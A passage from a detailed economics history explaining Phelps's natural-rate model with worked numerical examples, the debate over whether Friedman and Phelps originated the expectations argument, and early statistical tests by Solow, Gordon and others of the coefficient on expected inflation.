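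If the government then returns unemployment to 5 per cent, inflation stays at 2.5 per cent instead of falling back to zero, because everyone now expects 2.5 per cent and nothing happens to prove them wrong. If unemployment instead goes up to 7 per cent, inflation is still 1.5 per cent, whereas on the original curve it would be −1 per cent. In practice, unemployment is likely to overshoot the natural rate in this way. Phelps (1994) remarked that the simplest models allow a soft landing at the natural rate, but that unemployment should be expected to go past it when wages or prices are sticky.

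Since the first year, unemployment has risen from 3 to 7 per cent and inflation from 1 to 1.5 per cent. This is stagflation on a small scale, and it has happened without an oil price rise, a bad harvest or any other supply shock.

However, inflation falls between the fifth and sixth years. In these equations, unemployment and inflation can rise in the same year only if unemployment starts below u* and rises slowly. For example, if unemployment went from 3 to 3.5 per cent in the sixth year, inflation would rise from 3 to 3.25 per cent. Once unemployment is above u*, any further rise lowers inflation. If both rise from there, something outside the example must be the cause, such as a supply shock or an increase in u*.

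At 7 per cent unemployment, expected inflation falls by half a point a year, so it takes five years to return to zero. Undoing the effect of five years at two points below u* therefore takes five years at two points above it. The periods are equal because the example uses straight lines. Phelps's curve bends, so a shortfall in employment lowers inflation by less than an equal excess raises it. Removing the inflation would then take more unemployment than the boom had prevented.

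### If expected inflation counts for less than one

Suppose now that each point of expected inflation adds only 0.45 of a point to actual inflation, which is close to what some early statistical studies found. The first equation becomes

π = 0.45πᵉ − b(u − u*)

With everything else unchanged, holding unemployment at 3 per cent now gives inflation of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 per cent over the five years. The increases get smaller because less of each rise in expected inflation feeds back into prices. Setting π equal to πᵉ gives the rate at which inflation settles:

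π = 1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8

The government can keep unemployment at 3 per cent for ever if it accepts 1.8 per cent inflation. A long-run trade-off survives, but it is less favourable than the first year's. Each percentage point cut from unemployment permanently raises inflation by about 0.9 of a point instead of 0.5.

Phelps wrote in a footnote that if the curve shifts by less than the full change in expected inflation, the long-run curve slopes downward but is steeper than the short-run curves. He had analysed an example in the 1966 version. A steeper curve was enough for his purposes, because the government still had to weigh present gains against a worse trade-off later. But the claim that unemployment always returns to the natural rate requires the curve to shift by the full change, a coefficient of 1, so a coefficient of 0.45 would contradict it.

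Data from a short boom would not easily show which coefficient is right. In the second year, inflation is 1.5 per cent with a coefficient of one and 1.2 per cent with a coefficient of 0.45, and ordinary disturbances could hide a gap that small. By the fifth year the gap has widened, with inflation at 3.0 and 1.6 per cent respectively.

The theoretical case for a coefficient of one is that anything lower implies odd behaviour. If unemployment is at u* and everyone expects 10 per cent inflation, a coefficient of 0.45 means that firms raise their prices by only 4.5 per cent, although they expect other prices to rise by more than twice as much. Habit or fixed contracts might explain this for a year, but it is hard to see why firms would do it indefinitely.

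### Objections to the expectations formula

In every year of the boom in this example, actual inflation is exactly one point higher than people expected, even though they adjust their forecasts each year. In the 1970s, New Classical economists, who assumed rational expectations, objected that people would notice such a regular mistake and correct it. Phelps recalls in his autobiographical essay, *Edmund S. Phelps*, that this argument "made my head spin".

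Phelps never regarded the formula as a law of psychology. In the 1967 paper, he justified it with the case of a central bank trying to reduce inflation when the public is sceptical and will lower its forecasts only after they have repeatedly proved wrong. In his Nobel lecture, *Macroeconomics for a Modern Economy* (2006), he conceded that λ could not be the same in every disinflation, but defended the formula as an approximation to behaviour Keynes had described, in which people keep their picture of the economy until enough contrary evidence builds up to overturn it.

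Keynesian critics raised a different objection, that the model did not fit the Great Depression. With the numbers used above, unemployment of 15 per cent would lower inflation by 2.5 points each year it lasted, but prices in the 1930s did not fall faster and faster. Phelps replied that once people saw that the central bank was not trying to deepen the deflation, they would stop expecting it to get worse, and that by about 1934 they may have begun to expect prices to recover.

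That is a reasonable account of the 1930s, but if people may abandon the formula whenever circumstances change, nobody can use it to predict how fast inflation will rise or fall. Neither objection undermines the vertical long-run curve, which depends only on people eventually forecasting steady inflation correctly.

### Jobs now or inflation later

Most of the 1967 paper is about what a government should do if the model is right. For this, Phelps needed a cost of inflation that remains even when everyone expects it, and he used the cost of holding cash. Expected inflation raises nominal interest rates. Because cash earns no interest, people then keep less of it and spend more time on trips to the bank. At a high enough interest rate, which he called the "barter point", people stop using money altogether.

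On the other side he put the consumption that extra employment makes possible, minus the leisure it uses up. He assumed that the best level of employment, ignoring inflation, was somewhat above y*, because even in equilibrium some people cannot find the work they want. The government then chooses the path of employment that maximizes total well-being over all future years. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, had taken the same approach in 1928 to the problem of how much a nation should save. In Phelps's model, low expected inflation takes the place of Ramsey's capital. A government can build it up by giving up some well-being now, or run it down to have more now.

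Every optimal path ends with unemployment at u*. Holding unemployment below u* forever would lead to hyperinflation and finally to barter, and holding it above u* forever would waste resources. Governments differ only in how they get to u* and how much inflation they have when they arrive. Both depend on the discount rate, which measures how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay.

In Phelps's model, a government that does not discount the future should aim for inflation so low, or deflation if necessary, that nobody bothers to economise on cash. If people expect more inflation than that, the government should accept extra unemployment until their expectations come down, because the unemployment is temporary and the benefit is permanent. A government that discounts the future should settle for a higher final rate of inflation. If people currently expect less than this rate, its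 best policy is a boom. If they expect more, even this government should begin with slack. For example, if people expect 2 per cent inflation and the best final rate is 1 per cent, unemployment should be above u* at first.

The worked example shows how much the discount rate can matter. Lowering unemployment by one point for a single year, and then returning to u*, adds half a point to inflation that year and a quarter of a point in every later year. Suppose the public minds a year of one point more inflation a fifth as much as a year of one point more unemployment. The cost of the inflation, measured in points of unemployment for a year, is then

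0.1 + 0.05 / discount rate

At a discount rate of 10 per cent the loss is 0.6, less than the one point gained, so the boom is worth having. At 2 per cent the loss is 2.6, which exceeds the gain. In Phelps's model the harm from inflation grows faster than inflation, so even a very impatient government eventually ends the boom.

The conventional approach recommended choosing the best point on the current Phillips curve every year, which amounts to giving the future no weight. Phelps concluded that people who favoured a "high-pressure" economy were revealing a strong preference for the present. His conclusion holds only for those who accept his model, because someone who believed that the long-run curve sloped downward, or that u* was well below current unemployment, could favour a boom without being impatient.

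### Wages, vacancies and quitting

In the 1967 paper, Phelps took the equilibrium unemployment rate as given. In *Money-Wage Dynamics and Labor-Market Equilibrium* (1968), he used the cost of replacing staff to explain why there is such a rate and why it is not zero. According to his autobiography, the main idea came to him early one morning in September 1966, when he realised that a firm setting wages needs to know other firms' upcoming wages more than the future price level.

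In this model, new employees need training, and experienced employees have to leave production to provide it, so every resignation is expensive. A firm can reduce resignations by paying more than workers think they could earn elsewhere. It has to raise pay further above that level when unemployment is low, because people leave jobs more readily when they can easily find another.

Aghion, Frydman and colleagues (2001), in *Edmund S. Phelps and Modern Macroeconomics*, write the resulting wage equation in logarithms. Leaving out a term for changes in employment, it amounts to

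average wage = ψ(U) × expected average wage

where U is the unemployment rate and ψ falls as U rises. Suppose unemployment is so low that ψ is 1.02. Each firm then tries to pay 2 per cent more than it expects its rivals to pay. They cannot all succeed. The average wage turns out 2 per cent higher than firms expected, nobody has gained an advantage in keeping staff, and each firm tries again from the higher level. Wages chase wages, even if no union pushes and no cost of living has changed.

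The spiral stops at the unemployment rate where ψ equals one, because firms there are content to pay what they expect others to pay. This equilibrium rate has to be above zero, because with no unemployment workers would leave so freely that every firm would want to outbid the rest. Unemployment at the equilibrium rate is involuntary. The unemployed would take a job at the going wage, but firms will not cut pay to hire them, since lower pay would drive existing staff away. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006), describes Phelps's model as the first formal macroeconomic model of an "efficiency wage", a wage that a firm sets above the market-clearing level because doing so is profitable.

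In Phelps's model, job vacancies and unemployment exist together because firms and workers take time to find each other. The rate of hiring depends on the number of job seekers and vacancies, so employment changes gradually. After a boom, it can return to equilibrium while wages and prices change as people expect. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because unemployment can be below the level at which it eventually settles for a while without inflation exceeding expectations.

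The 1968 paper also makes an exception to the vertical curve. When average wage growth is very low, firms that are doing badly would need to cut money wages, and workers strongly resist such cuts. Actual wage growth may then fall by less than expected wage growth. The Academy notes that Phelps therefore allowed the long-run curve to slope downward at very low inflation but kept it vertical at higher rates.

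### Islands

Phelps still had to explain why firms and workers would misjudge wages elsewhere. In January 1969 he used unspent research money to hold a conference in Philadelphia for economists working on similar problems. The papers appeared in March 1970 as *Microeconomic Foundations of Employment and Inflation Theory*. The book included a new version of his wage paper, *Money wage dynamics and labor market equilibrium* (1970), which he later described as modified "but not for the better".

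In the 1970 volume, Phelps asked readers to picture an economy of separate islands, each with its own labour market. People on one island cannot see wages or prices on the others, and only a slow boat connects them. Suppose the central bank creates money and spending rises everywhere. Firms on each island see their sales rise but cannot tell whether the increase is local or general. Local increases are common, so firms treat at least part of this one as local.

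If everybody knew that spending had risen by 5 per cent on every island, wages and prices could all rise by 5 per cent at once and nothing real would change. But each firm underestimates how much the others will raise wages and prices, so it raises its own by less than 5 per cent and sells more. Its workers think their pay has improved compared with pay elsewhere, so fewer of them leave. Output and employment rise. As news arrives from the other islands, firms raise wages and prices again, workers learn that their pay had not improved compared with pay elsewhere, and the extra employment disappears.

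The story requires only that people decide before they can see what others have decided. Nobody has to be stupid, and wages don't have to be fixed by contract. In practice, infrequent pay reviews slow the adjustment further. Aghion and colleagues point out that Phelps included annual wage negotiations, staggered across firms, in part of the 1968 paper. In 1972, Robert Lucas, a contributor to the volume, used the islands to build a model with rational expectations.

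Phelps died in May 2026 at 92. RePEc's *Economics Nobel Prizes* lists that year's winners as Robert Hall, who wrote the jacket blurb for the 1970 volume, and Michael Woodford, one of Aghion's co-authors. They won for work on the microeconomic foundations of stabilisation policy.

### Friedman's premises and Phelps's

Economists usually treat the two men as having discovered the same thing. The table compares their assumptions.

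| | Friedman | Phelps |
|---|---|---|
| Why some unemployment remains without surprises | Market imperfections and the cost of finding jobs and moving to them | Firms pay extra to keep staff, which leaves some willing workers without jobs |
| What people misjudge | Workers misjudge prices, and so their real wage | Firms and workers misjudge wages at other firms |
| Why a surprise raises employment | Labour becomes cheaper for employers while workers think they earn more | Firms underestimate rivals' wages and prices, and fewer workers quit |
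| How expectations change | Slowly, over years or decades | By a function of the forecasting error (1967) |
| Effect of expected inflation on actual inflation | One for one | One for one, with the exceptions noted above |
| Policy | Steady growth of the money supply | Depends on how much the government discounts the future |

The Academy also notes that the two theories differ in the direction of causation. In Phelps's model, a shortage of labour leads firms to raise wages faster than anyone expected. In Friedman's theory, as he later interpreted it, unexpected inflation comes first and employment responds to it, although his 1967 example contains elements of both accounts.

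Phelps even said that he and Friedman had found "two distinct phenomena". By his account, Friedman had explained how many people choose to join the labour force, while he had explained how many of them cannot find work. This understates Friedman's account a little, since his example does include unemployed people taking jobs. But the distinction affects how one judges a boom. If people work more only because they have misread their real wage, they will regret it. If the boom gives jobs to people who already wanted them, it does some good while it lasts, and the objection to it is the inflation that remains afterwards.

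Friedman and Phelps reached the same conclusion by different routes, so it does not depend on a single account of who is mistaken. A critic who rejected Friedman's claim that workers misjudge their own real pay would still have to answer Phelps's claim that firms cannot see what their rivals are paying. But both men assumed that expected inflation passes fully into wages and prices, and that people come to expect steady inflation correctly. If the coefficient on expected inflation was really 0.45, the first assumption was false and both men were wrong about the long run.

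## Who had said it before, and who believed the opposite

Textbooks usually say that Friedman and Phelps corrected a widespread mistake. In this account, Samuelson and Solow presented Phillips's curve as a menu of choices between inflation and unemployment, and economists and governments came to believe that permanently higher inflation would permanently lower unemployment. Friedman and Phelps replied that people would come to expect the inflation, and the 1970s proved them right. Leeson compares the credit Friedman receives to that given to the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier, who used theory to predict Neptune's position before anyone had identified the planet.

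In *Nine views of the Phillips curve* (2019), the Oxford economist James Forder calls every part of this story false. He argues that the expectations argument was commonplace well before 1968 and that practically nobody in the 1960s thought inflation could lower unemployment for long. He makes the full case in a 2014 book, *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*.

### The expectations argument before 1967

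Forder's main evidence is more than a dozen early statements of the argument, most of them by prominent economists. Many appear in Forder (2008), *The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique*. In 1950, for example, W. A. Morton wrote that if a government planned to let prices rise by 10 per cent a year, sellers would raise their prices at once in anticipation, and the government would then have to permit still more inflation.

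Gottfried Haberler came closer to Friedman's argument in 1960. As creeping inflation continued, he wrote, unions would ask for larger wage increases to secure a real gain. If the authorities then held inflation to its old pace, unemployment would result. Steady inflation could keep creating jobs only if "unions, and everybody else, could be fooled indefinitely". Friedman used the same main steps in his 3 per cent example seven years later.

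At Samuelson and Solow's own talk in December 1959, the discussant Abba Lerner remarked that once people have adjusted to inflation, prices must rise "faster and faster" just to hold output where it is. By 1967 the British economist John Hicks was treating the matter as settled, and he introduced his discussion of it with "Nowadays, I think, we know the answer." He added that speeding up the inflation would not preserve the stimulus either, because people can expect acceleration too.

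Friedman had been making the argument for years. In *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, Forder traces it to 1949, when Friedman asked whether inflation would have to "become cumulative" to remain a solution to unemployment. In 1962 Friedman published an exercise asking students to explain why price theory gives no reason to expect a long-term relation between unemployment and the growth of money wages, so he presumably did not consider the answer a discovery. Phelps did not claim priority either, and in his 1968 paper he noted that Ludwig von Mises, William Fellner and Henry Wallich had already emphasised the problem.

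Forder uses the same material to support his view that the address was mainly a case for policy rules. Friedman had defended rules at length in 1948 and 1959, the second time with evidence about past policy mistakes, but he usually asserted the point about expectations in a few sentences. When he reprinted the address in a 1969 collection, he made it the fifth of thirteen chapters and did not suggest that it had overturned anything.

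The quotations show that neither Friedman nor Phelps invented the expectations argument. They are weaker evidence about what most economists believed, because a search for statements of an argument misses people who had never considered it or thought it unimportant. Forder writes that he would not know where to look for someone who denied it, but Leeson offers Samuelson as a possible example. By George Akerlof's account, Samuelson worked through early versions of the model at a blackboard in the academic year 1964–5 and doubted they were valid. The economist Orley Ashenfelter also told Leeson, a quarter of a century later, that many people at the 1967 conference had expected the profession to demolish both Friedman and his prediction.

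Such doubts were reasonable, partly because earlier warnings had not come true. In 1958 the Committee for Economic Development, a body of American business leaders and educators, warned that creeping inflation "cannot be held at a creep". Three years later consumer prices were rising by 1 per cent a year. Haberler could have answered that high unemployment, 6.7 per cent by then, had held inflation down. But economists who had heard the warning in the 1950s and then watched inflation fade had some reason to discount it in 1967.

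### Forecasts of inflation with unemployment

Leeson looked for a more specific belief, that inflation and unemployment would rise together. The *Journal of Commerce*, an American business newspaper, said in a February 1957 editorial that creeping inflation "will ultimately cause a decline in employment". Haberler wrote in 1961 that inflation might coincide with a recession, and that even mild inflation could cause one or make it harder to fight. Raymond Saulnier, who had chaired President Eisenhower's Council of Economic Advisers, predicted in 1963 that recession would follow inflation.

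Other economists predicted higher unemployment for reasons unrelated to expectations. They pointed to structural unemployment, which arises when unemployed people do not suit the available jobs. Charles Killingsworth observed in 1962 that more than 9 per cent of workers who had not finished eighth grade were unemployed, compared with almost no college graduates. Extra spending would therefore run into a shortage of skilled workers while many unskilled people remained unemployed. The high birth rates of the 1940s also meant a surge of young workers by 1970, which would raise unemployment because young workers change jobs often and spend more time between them.

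Most economists already expected inflation to rise, so anyone who also accepted these labour-market forecasts should have expected stagflation, even without believing in a natural rate that pulls unemployment back. Stagflation is therefore weaker evidence for Friedman and Phelps than it is usually taken to be. But the structural view behind those forecasts had done badly in the 1960s. Unemployment fell to 3.8 per cent in 1966, and Walter Heller, who had chaired President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, called the experience of 1965 and 1966 a "clear cut verdict" against it.

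In Britain, inflation and unemployment were visibly rising together before Friedman's lecture. Unemployment almost doubled between 1966 and 1967, partly, Leeson suggests, because new laws on redundancy pay and unemployment benefit made it easier to spend longer looking for work. The British economist A. J. Brown told Leeson that the joint rise had been visible "from about 1966", and that the lecture had a powerful effect because it fitted what people were seeing.

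### Expectations and the natural rate

The standard story conflates two claims that an economist could accept or reject separately. The expectations argument is that wages and prices come to include the steady inflation people have learned to expect. The natural-rate claim is that unemployment returns to one particular rate, which monetary policy cannot change. In the modern form of Phelps's model, the expectations argument means that the coefficient on expected inflation is one, while the natural-rate claim means that the equilibrium unemployment rate, u*, is the same at every rate of inflation.

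Someone could accept the expectations argument and still believe in a lasting trade-off by holding a view that Charles Schultze popularised in 1959. Demand is always moving from some industries to others, and workers in the shrinking industries strongly resist cuts in money wages. Suppose real wages in one of these industries must fall by 2 per cent to save its jobs. If prices are stable, employers have to cut pay by 2 per cent, but workers refuse and the employers lay people off. If prices are rising by 3 per cent, employers can raise pay by 1 per cent and keep the workers. Inflation saves these jobs even if everyone forecasts it correctly, because it lets real wages fall without a cut in money wages. On this view u* is lower at 3 per cent inflation than at zero, so the long-run curve slopes even though the coefficient on expected inflation is one.

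Forder reports that this view was widespread in the 1960s. He also sees a hint of it in the address, where Friedman accepts that faster money growth might help workers move to peacetime production after a war.

Forder considers the natural-rate claim the new part of Friedman's argument. Earlier writers had said that a policy that depends on deceiving people will not work for long. Friedman assumed, without saying so, that no other kind of policy could lower unemployment. That contradicted Schultze and the common Keynesian belief that a slack economy can expand without extra inflation.

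Friedman's wording suggests that he knew his argument about unemployment would meet resistance. In the July 1967 draft, he argued that full employment could not serve as a guide for monetary policy and told his audience that "it will be hard for you to believe that I am serious". In the printed address, he introduced the unemployment argument as going "more against the grain of current thinking". He gave no such warning about expectations.

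Even the natural-rate claim was not entirely new. Leeson credits Fellner (in 1959) and Saulnier (in 1963) with versions of the complete model. STOREP's *Fifty years of the natural rate hypothesis* (2018), the contents page of a journal issue on the two papers, lists an article by Mauro Boianovsky on possible anticipations by the Cambridge economists Robertson and Champernowne.

Friedman's critics mostly attacked his claim that the curve moves one for one with expected inflation. Solow tested this claim in 1968 and 1969 and concluded that it was wrong. He and others could have used Schultze's argument to explain why a trade-off might last, but Forder points out that few of them offered any theory. They therefore seemed to be defending the idea that people can keep making the same mistake forever. Albert Rees in 1970 and Tobin in 1972 did offer theories that could survive the expectations argument.

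Tobin, an opponent of Friedman, may have misread him. In *A Neglected Inconsistency in Milton Friedman's AEA Presidential Address*, Forder quotes Tobin as admitting in 1995 that, until he reread the address, he had thought Friedman accepted a Keynesian explanation of unemployment above the natural rate.

### Who defended a lasting trade-off

Forder has found only a few economists who seriously considered accepting permanent inflation for the sake of jobs. Sumner Slichter of Harvard was the best-known advocate in the 1950s, and Grant Reuber tried to calculate the best rate of inflation for Canada in the early 1960s. On Forder's reading, most authors used the Phillips curve to measure how badly full employment and stable prices conflicted, and looked for ways to reduce the conflict. *Friedman's Nobel Lecture and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2010) adds that very few of those who did favour inflation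 relied on reasoning that Friedman's criticism could weaken.

The Kennedy Council's 1962 report supports him. In it, the Council warned that raising demand once unemployment had reached 4 per cent would bring "only minor increases in employment and output" and major increases in wages and prices. The Council regarded 4 per cent as a limit and did not plan to accept higher inflation in order to push unemployment lower.

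Robert Gordon gives a different account of the decade in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve* (2018), recalling that economists discussed policy as a choice of the best point on the curve. The Democrats supposedly minded unemployment more than the Republicans did, so they would choose a point with lower unemployment and higher inflation. According to Leeson, Gordon himself found Friedman's views "outrageous" when he joined a Chicago workshop in 1968 but "remarkably sensible" when he left in 1973.

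The most detailed reply to Forder, Phil Magness's polemical blog post *Historical Revision and the alleged "myth" of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, concerns Samuelson. Magness quotes Solow's 1978 recollection of the day he and Samuelson first looked at Phillips's diagrams. Samuelson asked whether the relation looked "reversible", meaning that an economy could move back and forth along it, and both were inclined to think so. In 1965 their passage on the menu reappeared in a popular collection under the title "Our menu of policy choices". In a public debate in 1967 Samuelson said, "Macroeconomic policy can determine where you are on the Phillips curve." He also spoke of bad "short- or long-run" curves, which suggests that he believed the long-run curve sloped.

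Samuelson apparently believed that a government's choice of a point on the Phillips curve could shift the curve, but not that the shift would wipe out the whole gain. Leeson quotes him conceding in December 1965 that Eisenhower's austerity might have given America a better Phillips curve. In the 1967 debate, Samuelson also said it was "true in part" that lower unemployment today means higher unemployment tomorrow.

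Magness also acknowledges that Samuelson did not recommend inflation for its own sake. In a 1964 memo to President Johnson, a committee led by Samuelson proposed antitrust enforcement, job programmes and freer trade to hold prices down as employment rose. Forder is therefore right that few economists campaigned for inflation. But Magness's evidence shows that Samuelson, one of the most influential economists in the country, thought governments could use the trade-off, which Friedman and Phelps denied.

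Nelson lists seven fallacies about Friedman's 1968 presidential address, two of which concern who had the idea first. Conversable Economist's *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018) quotes his comments on both. Nelson agrees with Forder that Friedman had already outlined the natural-rate hypothesis in public several times in the 1950s and 1960s. But he rejects the suggestion that Samuelson and Solow already had the Friedman–Phelps curve, and he thinks critics are right to read the pair's paper as proposing a permanent trade-off. Another fallacy on the list is that Friedman assumed perfectly flexible wages. Franco Modigliani, a leading Keynesian, read him that way in 1977, although Friedman's definition of the natural rate explicitly included market imperfections.

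Arthur Okun, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers in 1968, wrote in 1975 that "we are all accelerationists now" and that one had to admire the accuracy of the theory's pessimism. His remark implies that not everyone had accepted the accelerationist prediction from the start.

### Credit and surprise

Friedman and Phelps were among the first to state the expectations argument in terms of the Phillips curve. Forder thinks this helped them get the credit, but that timing mattered more. When statistical researchers turned to the rising inflation of the early 1970s, Friedman's and Phelps's papers were convenient to cite because they were the latest statements of a familiar point. Economists first used "Friedman's idea" as a label for the argument, but younger ones who did not know the older literature took it to mean that he had thought of it. Friedman encouraged this belief in his Nobel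 lecture, where he presented the episode as a scientific theory replacing a mistaken one.

Leeson gives Friedman more credit. The earlier warnings were scattered, and many lacked a model to explain both why the Phillips curve had fitted the data and why it would stop. Friedman supplied such a model in a form that economists could easily remember, and Phelps supplied the equations. On this evidence, no one person deserves credit for the expectations argument, but Friedman and Phelps deserve most of the credit for combining it with a natural rate and working out the consequences.

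The prediction was less surprising than the textbooks suggest, though how much less depends on which economist heard it. Haberler and Hicks already assumed that steady inflation would stop creating jobs. Samuelson accepted part of the argument, and Solow thought his statistics contradicted it. Fewer economists in 1967 believed that the entire gain in employment would disappear, so that claim was riskier and deserves more credit if it was right. Whether the prediction was right depends on how wages, prices and employment behaved after 1967, regardless of who had made the argument earlier.

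## Early statistical tests that went against the theory, 1968–1976

Friedman and Phelps's natural-rate theory requires a one-point rise in expected inflation to add one point to actual inflation. From 1968 to 1971, economists who estimated this effect in the United States kept finding a coefficient well below one, which would leave room for a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The estimates rose to about one within a few years, and Thomas Sargent and Robert Lucas showed that the early tests could have rejected the theory even if it was true.

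### How the tests worked

Mulvey and Trevithick, in *The Expectations Hypothesis and the Theory of Inflation*, a review from the time of the debate, reduce the dispute to one number, written here as α:

inflation = f(U) + α × expected inflation

The theory says that α is one, while a value of zero would mean that expectations do not move the Phillips curve at all.

No survey recorded how much inflation ordinary workers expected, so researchers estimating α used past inflation instead. Most used a weighted average of earlier rates, with weights that added up to one, as in adaptive expectations. Others put the past rates straight into the equation and added up their coefficients. For example, if the coefficients on the last three years of inflation are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, they sum to 0.45, and three years of 4 per cent inflation add 1.8 points to this year's rate, whereas under the theory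 they should add 4.

Frank Brechling tested the theory in 1968 without measuring expectations. If Friedman and Phelps were right, inflation at a given unemployment rate should be higher when unemployment is rising after a boom than when it was falling beforehand, because people have come to expect more inflation in the meantime. Brechling used an equation he had estimated from American data to calculate inflation as unemployment moved smoothly from 9 per cent to 3 and back. Calculated inflation was higher while unemployment was falling, the opposite of the prediction. But Phillips had found a similar pattern in British wages and thought that employers bid harder for workers when business was improving. That effect could hide a slower shift in expectations, so Brechling's result was weak evidence against the theory.

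### Solow and Gordon

Solow's test, published in 1969, was more thorough. He used both British and American figures but trusted the American ones more. His equation explained price growth using wages, output per worker, farm prices, the use of industrial capacity, and expected inflation, with allowances for the Korean War and the wage-price guideposts. He did not know how fast people revise their expectations, so he tried eleven speeds, from no revision to full correction every quarter. The coefficient on expected inflation was significantly below one at every speed. It was 0.40 at the speed he preferred, which assumes people correct four-tenths of their error each quarter.

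That figure slightly overstates the case against the theory. Solow's equation had a separate coefficient of about 0.25 on wages, which also rise with prices in the long run. Leaving farm prices aside, the number to compare with one is therefore nearer 0.65, which is still low enough to imply a lasting trade-off.

Solow limited his defence of the trade-off to irregular price rises of a few per cent a year. He conceded that the trade-off was less favourable in the long run than at first. "It may not be 'permanent'," he wrote, "but it is long enough for me."

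Robert Gordon, then at Friedman's own university, tested the accelerationist prediction directly in *The Recent Acceleration of Inflation and Its Lessons for the Future* (1970). He estimated one equation for wages and another for prices from quarterly data for 1951 to 1969. He took his weights on past inflation from interest rates, following Fisher's reasoning that lenders charge more when they expect inflation. About 70 per cent of the weight fell on the latest year. In the wage equation, the coefficient on expected inflation was 0.45, which Gordon called "very substantially less than 1". Its standard error, a measure of sampling error, was 0.09, so the estimate was about six standard errors below one. The estimate was less precise than this suggests, because Gordon used overlapping four-quarter changes, but he reported that shorter changes led to the same conclusion.

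In the price equation, a 1 per cent rise in wages eventually raised prices by 0.95 per cent. Together, the equations describe a wage-price spiral in which each round is less than half the size of the last, so inflation settles down. Gordon calculated where it would settle at different unemployment rates:

| Unemployment (%) | Steady inflation (%) |
|---|---|
| 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 4.8 | just under 2.5 |
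| 6.0 | 1.1 |
| 6.8 | 0 |

Gordon's trade-off between inflation and unemployment was worse than the one Samuelson and Solow had described in 1960. They had put stable prices at about 5½ per cent unemployment. Gordon's figure was more than a percentage point higher, although he used a different price index.

Gordon had other reasons for rejecting acceleration. His equations reproduced the inflation of 1964 to 1969 with an average quarterly error of 0.17 of a point, though this is less impressive because he had estimated them from those same years. When he forced the coefficient to equal one, the fit became very poor. Inflation had also eased in 1967 and early 1968 while the labour market stayed tight, when the accelerationists would have expected it to keep rising. But the pause was short. By his figures, consumer prices rose by 2.8 per cent during 1967, 4.7 per cent during 1968 and 5.8 per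 cent during 1969.

### How economists read the results

When Gordon presented his paper at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, Solow said that the accelerationist idea "gets essentially no support from the data" and suggested leaving it out of the discussion. Samuelson asked about research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that had reached the opposite conclusion. Gordon and Solow replied that the St. Louis researchers had built the theory into their model instead of testing it.

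Tobin, whose own estimates were also below one, thought the debate repeated the one between Keynes and his opponents in the 1930s. He attributed a low coefficient to money illusion, in which workers do not fully allow for rising prices when they accept a money wage. He was replying to Phillip Cagan, who had admitted he believed the coefficients should sum to one in the long run. Tobin predicted, apparently with some irony, that a study would sooner or later produce "the magic number one".

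Robert Hall made the most important objection at the Brookings meeting. He accepted that Gordon had found a consistent account of the previous twenty years, but said those years had not tested the accelerationist theory, because the United States had not had inflation for long enough. If people expected the lowest inflation rate of the past five years, then on Gordon's consumer price figures they would have expected only 1.2 per cent in 1969, when prices rose by 5.8 per cent. Expected inflation would hardly have moved since the early 1950s, so nobody could have measured its effect even if its true coefficient was one.

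Gordon answered that after four years of high employment and inflation, any acceleration of expectations should have shown up in his results. This was a fair reply, because no data can count against the theory if its defenders may pick whatever rule for expectations protects it. But Solow himself partly agreed with Hall, and thought the accelerationist hypothesis would probably show up more strongly if prices rose by 4 per cent "year in and year out".

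### The estimates rise towards one

Gordon's equations failed almost immediately. He had forecast that inflation would fall from 4.8 per cent in late 1969 to 3 per cent by mid-1971 if output followed the path planned by the Council of Economic Advisers. A year later, Gordon (1971) reported that the equations had underpredicted price increases throughout 1970, by a margin that grew to 2 percentage points in the last quarter. According to *Prices in 1970*, a Brookings report, inflation rose from 4.3 per cent in 1969 to 4.7 per cent in 1970, although unemployment had risen significantly.

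Gordon (1976), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Inflation and Unemployment*, recalls that published American estimates of the coefficient on expected inflation were significantly below one until 1971. The estimates rose as each additional year of rising inflation entered the data, and by 1972, using data up to early 1971, he could no longer reject a value of one.

Gordon and, separately, Otto Eckstein and Roger Brinner proposed an explanation in 1972. While inflation fluctuates around zero, people have little reason to consider it when setting wages and prices. Once prices are clearly trending upwards, ignoring inflation becomes expensive, and people adjust fully. On this "threshold" view, the coefficient really was low in the 1950s and rose later. The idea is plausible, but Gordon, Eckstein and Brinner proposed it after the estimates had begun to move, and it made the theory compatible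 with both the old and new results.

Goutsmedt (2017) dates Gordon's acceptance of the natural-rate hypothesis to after 1975. In *Can the Inflation of the 1970s be Explained?* (1977), Gordon found that the data had been part of the original problem. He re-estimated a slightly changed version of the wage equation he had published in 1971, using the government's revised figures, and the coefficient on inflation rose. With two more quarters of data, up to mid-1971, it was 1.09. "Ironically", he wrote, the natural-rate hypothesis was "vindicated by the revisions in the official data".

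The remark weakens the early tests more than it supports the theory. Solow and Gordon had treated a coefficient below one as a fairly secure finding, yet revised statistics for almost the same years removed it. Gordon also noted that a measure of how unevenly unemployment was spread across groups of workers could explain wage growth in place of high coefficients on inflation. The revised data favoured the high coefficients, whereas the old data had favoured the unemployment measure.

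Predictions for later years were better evidence. Gordon used equations based on data up to mid-1971 to predict wages through 1976, and they were more accurate when he required the coefficients on inflation to sum to one. One version came within 0.1 per cent of the total rise in wages. But that version used a price index that excluded food and energy, and a measure of demand he had chosen after experimenting. With his original measures of the labour market, the error was a little over 1 per cent.

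The 1977 results also conflicted with part of Friedman's account. In his 3 per cent example, workers notice that the things they buy cost more and ask for higher pay. In the 1977 results, wages followed the prices of what firms sold, and the prices of what workers bought had no separate effect. Gordon concluded that firms' demand for labour mattered more than workers' needs.

### Sargent's objection

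In 1971 the American economist Thomas Sargent argued that the tests had a logical flaw. People use past inflation to forecast inflation, and their forecasts then affect wages and prices. A regression of current inflation on past inflation measures only the combined effect of these two steps. To isolate the effect of the forecasts, a researcher has to know how people make them, and nearly all had assumed that the weights people put on past inflation add up to one.

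Suppose that inflation averages 2 per cent and that half of any departure from the average disappears by the next year. A sensible person then forecasts

expected inflation = 1 + 0.5 × last year's inflation

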